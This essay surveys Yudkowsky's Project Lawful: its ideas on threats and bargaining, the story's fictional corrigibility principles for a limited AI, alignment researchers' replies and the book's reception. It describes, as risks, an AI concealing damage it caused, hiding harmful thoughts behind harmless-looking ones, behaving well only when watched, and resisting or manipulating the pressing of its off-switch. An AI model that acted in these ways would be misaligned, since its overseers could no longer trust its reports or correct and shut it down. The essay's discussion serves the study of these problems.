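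A threatener could also try to resemble something that can't make choices. Sensible drivers swerve to avoid a boulder, so a threatener might gain by being as unresponsive as one. The usual answer depends on how the boulder got there. If somebody put it on the road because drivers swerve, it is part of a threat. Yudkowsky gives the example of a robot programmed to reject any offer below $9 out of $10. If somebody designed it to do that, one should offer $9 at most 55% of the time. But a farmer shouldn't reject a field for yielding an "unfair" amount of grain.

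In practice the two can be hard to tell apart. A company may give its customer service staff no authority to grant refunds, so that arguing with them is as useless as arguing with a stone. The customer can at least guess that the company did this on purpose. Somebody facing an unfamiliar agent may not be able to tell, and will sometimes refuse to move out of the way of a real boulder.

The formal theory is also missing. Yudkowsky wrote in 2016 that nobody had derived a solution for two such agents from first principles. A stronger result exists for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses the logic of provability to construct programs that read each other's code before playing once. These programs can cooperate even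 when their code differs, and they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. But players in that game only have to recognise that they should both cooperate, while bargainers also have to choose among many possible splits.

The Shapley value can reward a player for being able to harm another. In the earlier example, suppose A gains the power to destroy everything that B earns alone. B's 4 becomes 0, and the shares become 7 for A and 5 for B, although A has contributed nothing new. The ROSE value, an alternative from 2022, gives the same shares whether or not the players have this power, but it is still vulnerable to threats that depend on what the other player does.

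Other research tries to limit the harm that threats do. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, published an agenda on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how agents bargain that leave everyone at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. The agenda links to Yudkowsky's 2013 post.

### When a warning is a threat

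A threat is a commitment to act against one's own interests in order to make another agent give way. A bank that says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage isn't making a threat in this sense. The bank wants its money back and would sell the house even if doing so influenced no borrowers. A homeowner who ignored the warning on principle would lose the house.

Dath ilan applies the same idea to crime. According to an aside in Keltham's class, most cities would exclude somebody who set another person on fire, because their residents would prefer not to be set on fire. That reason applies whether or not the exclusion deters anybody else.

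Deterrence is harder to classify. In the 1950s the United States warned that it would respond with massive nuclear retaliation if the Soviet Union took West Berlin. Retaliating would have been ruinous for the United States, and the warning was meant to change Soviet behaviour, so it fits the definition of a threat. Its defenders could say that a deterrent protects what somebody already has, while an extortionist demands something more. But that requires the two sides to agree on who is entitled to what, and they disagreed about Berlin. Yudkowsky wants agents to ignore threats and still be able to deter attacks, but Project Lawful doesn't provide a calculation that would force both sides to agree on whether a warning is a threat or legitimate deterrence.

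### Keltham's case against Pharasma

In *the meeting of their minds*, Keltham opposes Pharasma, the goddess who controls Creation and its system of afterlives. He plans to end Hell, by destroying Creation if necessary, which could involve releasing Rovagug, a being who would kill everyone he knows in Golarion. Carissa thinks Creation will very likely end, the worst possible outcome by her values. Whether Creation survives depends largely on whether Pharasma would rather change it than lose it.

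If Keltham sincerely thinks that no Creation would be better than one with Hell in it, then destroying it is what he would do if he and Pharasma failed to agree. Negotiators call this a best alternative to a negotiated agreement, and Pharasma can take it into account as a homeowner takes the bank's plans into account. But if Keltham had made himself more willing to destroy Creation because he expected her to yield, he would resemble the robot that somebody designed to demand $9, and she would have good reason to refuse.

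This is why Keltham doesn't dull his pain at the thought of killing everyone. The original Keltham might have lost his nerve at the last moment. He might also have believed, deep down, that Pharasma would yield to a version of him that felt less pain, so that he would never have to carry out the plan. In either case, dulling the pain would make him a greater danger to her than he was with his original preferences. He can't be sure how she would interpret such a change in a mind as inconsistent as his. He even limits how far he repairs his damaged personality, in case he becomes too different from the person who first made the decision.

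By this scene, magic has made him so intelligent that he can think about the plan without triggering the pain. He intends to return to his ordinary way of thinking before he makes his last decision as a mortal and touches the Starstone, which would turn him into a god. The pain will be present when it might affect his choice or the kind of god he becomes.

His plan fits the story's rule if he would carry it out even if Pharasma couldn't respond. He appears to meet this condition. He intends to remember at the end that he doesn't want to kill everyone, and that he will do it anyway if nothing else can end Creation in its present form. He also takes no credit for the chance that a god will intervene, and treats his choice as morally equivalent to destroying Creation. Hoping that Pharasma will give way doesn't make the plan a threat, just as a bank can hope for payment and still be willing to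 repossess the house. But she has to judge his sincerity from the mind of an inconsistent human, and his precautions can only reduce that problem.

The rule doesn't cover whether his preference is a good one. Keltham thinks the dead may wake up in other worlds, as he did, though he worries that these could be as unpleasant as Golarion. Carissa thinks that ceasing to exist is far worse than going to Hell, and that a copy in another universe would save almost nothing of what matters. Trillions of people would die if the negotiation failed, and many of them might agree with her. Keltham can be honest with Pharasma and still be wrong to make that choice for them.

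## AI in the stories and the response of alignment readers

Dath ilan's AI project appears only in the background of the stories, because almost nobody there knows about it. It began a few generations before the time of Thellim, the matchmaker. The highest Keeper called the Nine Legislators to a secret meeting, then addressed a closed assembly of the Representatives with the Nine beside her. She told them that the universe was more dangerous than people had hoped, and that Civilization had to turn much of its effort from thriving to surviving. She wanted to slow or halt several major technologies and introduce far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered. About a fifth of the world's cleverest people would pretend to burn out or retire, then work on a secret project.

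The Keeper could have explained her reasons to the Representatives, but she kept them secret because nothing was yet in place to stop the information from spreading.

Ordinary dath ilani see only traces of this, which the narrator of Yudkowsky's 2014 April Fool's post noticed after he had left. At home nobody discussed nanotechnology, engineered viruses or advanced machine intelligence, and progress in computing had stalled. Yet the decision theory of self-modifying agents got a surprising amount of publicity. He guessed that the authorities wanted as many people as possible to check the theory their AI developers were using. In the 2021 question session, Yudkowsky added that dath ilan's schools teach that a very intelligent agent can have almost any goal, and that a measure of success stops being a good guide once something optimises for it hard enough. Both ideas matter for AI, but the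 schools supposedly teach them to prepare people for aliens or economic breakdown.

Dath ilan makes many decisions with the help of prediction markets, in which people bet on the results of a policy. Keltham also finds it odd that the Keepers have bet against teaching average children more computer science. Their only stated reason is a forecast that people would later vote the extra teaching a mistake. Keltham trusts them but admits that corrupt Keepers could steer Civilization in the same way.

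Another market, in which Keepers may also trade, gives a 97% chance that the frozen dead will eventually live again. Yudkowsky has confirmed that this means dath ilan would solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, in about 97% of cases. The estimate reflects his view of what a well-coordinated world could do with a fifth of its talent and plenty of time.

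### Serving a superintelligent god

In Golarion, superintelligent beings already exist as gods. They can tell their followers very little, so mortals have to work out how to serve them. Early in Project Lawful, Abadar, the god of trade, makes a bargain with Asmodeus that Keltham may leave Cheliax if he wishes, and that until then nobody may torture him or control his mind. Asmodeus passes this on to his priests, who must decide what he would want in situations his orders don't mention. They lie because the orders don't forbid it. Later a devil brings a cryptic message suggesting that Asmodeus has plans for Carissa, which the priests also have to interpret.

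Aspexia Rugatonn, the head of the Chelish church, is very good at this and is often annoyed by people who aren't. A priest who follows only the words of an order is little use once circumstances change, and one who acts on a private theory of what Asmodeus wants may do real damage. An AI system is corrigible if it does not resist being corrected or shut down by its operators. Rugatonn becomes emotional only once, when somebody finally explains corrigibility to her as well as she could have explained it herself.

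The reversal lets readers see corrigibility from the point of view of the one who has to be corrigible. It also leaves out much of what makes the real problem hard, because Asmodeus is far cleverer than his priests, while the operators of a superintelligent AI would be far less clever than the system they were trying to correct.

The gods' dealings with each other also decide the ending. They know decision theory, which a treaty forbids them to teach mortals, and they refuse to give in to threats. Nethys, the god of magic, has seen other versions of these events and wants Keltham to succeed, but he would rather keep Creation as it is than destroy it. If his help made the difference, the other gods would treat Keltham's demands as a threat from Nethys and refuse to negotiate. He therefore never removes an obstacle until Keltham has shown he can overcome it alone.

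Keltham becomes a minor god and uses physics unknown to the other gods to build weapons that could destroy Creation. The other gods agree to shut down Hell, stop holding back mortal technology and make some improvements to mortal life that take few resources. He then puts himself into stasis, hoping the future will feel less alien to him.

One reviewer who admires the story points out that its gods are "quite fine-tuned" to make corrigibility and functional decision theory important. For example, the bargain depends on the gods being able to check whether Keltham really prefers destruction. Real AI systems may have no such way to check, so success in Golarion is little evidence that the same reasoning would work between them.

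### Principles for a limited AI

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The most popular comment said that many other people could have written it, and some readers asked why he hadn't challenged anyone to try. He doubted that such tests persuade people but decided to hold one anyway. He had just spent an afternoon drafting a 2,169-word Project Lawful tag on the principles of corrigibility, and he invited LessWrong readers to write something better before he posted it. As far as he knew, he had invented almost all such principles himself.

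In the story, the list comes from the secret project, the Basement of the World. The researchers there think a limited AI, which they call "the Thing", would be dangerous whatever the safeguards. They don't intend to build one, but they have worked out the theory in case they ever need one in a hurry.

The Thing's task must have limits in space, time, knowledge and effort. The list's example is an animated broom ordered to fill a cauldron. If nobody tells it how long the cauldron must stay full, or that a 99.9% chance that it's full is as good as 99.99%, the broom will keep pouring until it floods the workshop. The Thing's thinking must be limited too. It looks at ten members of a category instead of all of them, and it stops searching for a strategy after five minutes even if it hasn't found one.

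It should also accept the first adequate solution. The best of a huge number of solutions is likely to be extreme in some respect, and pushing one quality to an extreme tends to push others there too. The Thing also scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and ignores possibilities with a probability below about one in a million, because otherwise a tiny chance of an unimaginably large harm could dominate everything it does. Because scores stay between 0 and 1, ignoring one such possibility changes the expected score by less than a millionth. If the Thing can't find a good enough plan without considering such remote events, it should stop and report an error.

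A low-impact solution changes little beyond what the task requires. A flooded workshop is a large side effect that most ways of filling a cauldron would avoid. The researchers admit that they find low impact much easier to name than to define mathematically. A system told to make its impact as small as possible might freeze the universe in place, or cure a patient's cancer and then ensure the patient still died, because a survivor would go on to affect the world.

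If an ordinary banana will do the job, the Thing should use it rather than genetically engineer a special one. But it shouldn't look for the least surprising solution, because that would be another extreme. A LessWrong reader who answered the challenge made a related distinction between principles that guide the designers and targets that the running system pursues. Some items on the reader's own list would be dangerous as targets, and the frozen universe shows how low impact could be one of them.

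Dath ilan regards a simple off-switch as a solved problem. Its researchers also want every machine and plan that the Thing produces to have one, because switching off the Thing would not necessarily stop them.

The Thing should also avoid modelling other minds. Suppose it begins to wonder whether hostile aliens have put it in a simulation and will punish it unless it influences its operators in a certain way. It might decide that most copies of itself are in such simulations, and therefore do what the aliens want. If it never thinks about minds in that detail, the aliens can't influence it with such threats. The rule also prevents it from creating conscious beings by imagining them too accurately.

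Some of the other principles help people check the Thing's work. It should think in concepts that its operators can understand, and leave important steps to them when they can do those steps themselves. A separate component should assess whether a plan has long-term effects, and the planning component shouldn't use the result to improve its plans. The designers also shouldn't give the Thing a complete description of their values, even if they have one, because a single reversed sign could make it minimise those values instead of maximising them.

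Under the last and most general principle, a Thing that understood corrigibility could work out safeguards its designers had forgotten, such as off-switches for its creations, by imagining what people in the designers' position would want. Dath ilan's researchers find the idea elegant but wouldn't try to build it in a hurry, because it is much harder to define than the other principles. They think anyone who could build something so sophisticated and trust it should build an AI that is actually good instead.

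### Replies to the challenge

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought a list of features such as "shuts down when asked" was the wrong level of abstraction. He didn't see what anyone would do with a long list of them, and wanted to know how a system's training or operation would make it corrigible.

Christiano's own approach starts from how people judge an AI's behaviour. Suppose an AI breaks a vase while cleaning a house. The owner would rate it fairly well for admitting this and worse for a clumsy attempt to hide it. But if the AI hid the damage perfectly, the owner would notice nothing and give it the best rating. Honesty and successful concealment therefore both get good ratings, with badly rated behaviour in between. Christiano calls the distinction between them "crisp" because it doesn't depend on exactly where one draws the line. He hopes this makes corrigibility easier to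 learn than a collection of unrelated rules.

A reader asked how the gap would help anyone build a powerful system that stayed on the right side of it. Christiano replied that he couldn't define the two groups precisely, and that if anyone could, the problem would probably be solved. Another reply suggested that the approaches complement each other, since some principles on a list might widen the gap. For instance, a good cover-up often requires many changes to the world, so a low-impact system would find it harder to move from honesty to successful deception.

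Jan Kulveit accepted Yudkowsky's terms, though he said they weren't the ones he would normally use, and wrote his own list in about 40 minutes. It includes bounded goals and short time horizons, as Yudkowsky's does, but also has ideas that Yudkowsky's lacks:

- The AI pays a small cost for every step of computation, and the cost rises steeply as it thinks more.
- The AI wants to stop existing, and finishing its task is the easiest way to do so.
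- Small, fast programs outside the AI react if it starts behaving strangely.
- The AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation, so it has a reason to behave as if people are testing it.

The last of these conflicts with the story's list, which is meant to stop the Thing from wondering who might be simulating it. A system that behaves well because its operators may be watching could behave badly if it came to think hostile aliens were watching instead. But a rule against modelling minds is hard to follow for any AI that has to talk to people.

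Kulveit thought that a capable writer using GPT-3 could expand his notes to ten times their length within a few days. The contest had no judge or scoring rules, so it couldn't settle whether Yudkowsky's list was better. The replies show that other people could quickly produce many such principles, including some missing from Yudkowsky's list, but not that anyone could make them work.

Researchers on Earth are still far from treating the off-switch as trivial. A system whose goal is to finish its task has a reason to keep people away from the switch, and if its designers compensate by rewarding shutdown, it has a reason to get somebody to press it. Elliott Thornley's 2024 version of the problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise does its job well. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) starts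 by revising that statement of the problem, partly to specify the circumstances in which the agent has to shut down.

Recent work overlaps with the list, but this doesn't show that researchers took the ideas from the story. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes an agent with five separate goals, in order of priority: deferring to people, preserving access to the off-switch, telling the truth, having a low impact and completing a bounded task. Doing the task well can't make up for failing at a higher goal. The paper's more likely sources are a 2015 paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and others, from which it adapts its definition of corrigibility, and Yudkowsky's earlier serious writing about some of the story's principles.

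Other researchers have pursued the general principle that dath ilan would leave out. In *0. CAST*, Max Harms argues that corrigibility is a simple idea from which obedience, low impact and willingness to shut down follow. He names Yudkowsky and Christiano among his influences. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training AI systems with the one overriding goal of helping particular people guide, correct and control them. If Harms is right, a list like the story's mostly describes the results of corrigibility, and an AI that learned the central idea could supply missing items. But the AI might instead learn something that only resembles corrigibility and generalise from that. Harms considers the plan risky and thinks it more important to stop the race to superintelligence.

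### How alignment readers judged Project Lawful

A review posted on LessWrong at the end of 2024 probably introduced more alignment readers to Project Lawful than anything else. The site's editors "curated" it, emailing it to about 30,000 people, about half of whom usually open such emails. The reviewer had read Yudkowsky's essays but only understood how his ideas fit together after reading the story, and called it the most explicit statement of his philosophy. But the reviewer also thought the philosophy's claim to almost mathematical certainty was unjustified, and that its predictions about AI were more like those of a worldview than of a tested theory.

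Some readers replied that the review focused too much on the lectures. One said that the plot can give people an intuition for corrigibility before they reach the list, and can also teach them why it is risky to train a mind to have pleasant, readable thoughts. Cheliax, for example, punishes disloyal thinking, so its people learn not to think honestly about anything that might lead to heresy. An AI rewarded for harmless-looking thoughts might similarly learn to hide harmful ones.

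Another reader said that Project Lawful and lintamande's other glowfic had improved their understanding of honour, honesty and trustworthiness. This reader felt better able to explain whether and why a moral rule is worth following, but couldn't tell how much of the change came from Project Lawful. These reports describe what readers feel they have learned, and nobody seems to have tested whether these readers keep their promises more often.

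LessWrong members disagreed about how to treat Project Lawful in the site's review of the best posts of 2022, where the story was represented only by Yudkowsky's short announcement of it. One member, who had read about 15% of the story, voted −1 because the announcement contained none of its ideas and extracting them would be very difficult. The member noted that a $10,000 prize for compiling the economist Robin Hanson's writing had gone unclaimed for more than two years. Another gave the story +9, the highest possible vote, for teaching them what to ask about an unfamiliar civilisation, but disliked the constant suspicion and deception and didn't know how to include the story in a collection of posts either. A third argued that the lessons only work as a package, because readers have to watch characters try them and fail.

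The material readers have extracted from the story supports both sides. The lectures have an index, the corrigibility list circulates separately, and one reader invented the ROSE value while trying to predict the ending. The jellychip rule has also spread well beyond the story. These are all fairly self-contained, but it is much harder to quote a passage that would teach somebody to be trustworthy. That may be why readers who value the story's lessons about trustworthiness tend to recommend the whole book.

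Few people will follow that recommendation. One reader who did took about six weeks, at three hours a day, and wouldn't have wanted the story shorter. Another had spent 16 months making a podcast about a web novel of 1.6 million words, but gave up on Project Lawful after 200,000 words, by which point the plot had taken one major turn. This reader estimated that an ordinary novel would have covered the same events in 25,000 words. Even some admirers would cut the story to a third of its length. Its digressions include complaints about conventional statistics and a few pages on Yudkowsky's arguments on Twitter.

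Eric Herboso reviewed the unfinished *Mad investor chaos and the woman of asmodeus* on Goodreads in January 2022, giving it five stars but also wanting to warn people away from it. Herboso, who is asexual, loved the premise but found the sex scenes so distracting that he thought the story would be better without most of them. He thought the lessons also interrupted the story, but that removing them would spoil it because each one helps readers understand what Keltham was doing earlier. Another Goodreads reviewer found Carissa so convincing that they became less sure that reducing suffering should come before everything else, a position closer to her side of the argument with Keltham than to his.

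One of the more detailed assessments of Project Lawful is an entry in the blog Astral Codex Ten's *2025 Non-Book-Review Contest* (2025), which accepted reviews of anything except books. The entry treats the story as a role-playing game, a conspiracy story, a mathematics textbook and a romance. It rates the conspiracy highest for execution, because both Keltham and the people deceiving him behave intelligently. The reviewer is less happy with the ending, finding that Yudkowsky's characters begin to sound alike because Lintamande writes less of the later story, and that the last two threads read more like a summary. The reviewer forgives this because the plot had become too complicated to finish properly, and still recommends the story.

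Nobody appears to have surveyed how many people have read Project Lawful. On Goodreads, 51 people had rated the first volume, and 40 gave it four or five stars, but people who gave up early are less likely to leave a rating. The audience is large enough to support a podcast version with 195 episodes, about 150 hours in all, and the read-along podcast. Major newspapers and magazines have often written about Yudkowsky and his warnings about AI, but discussion of Project Lawful has stayed mostly on blogs and forums.
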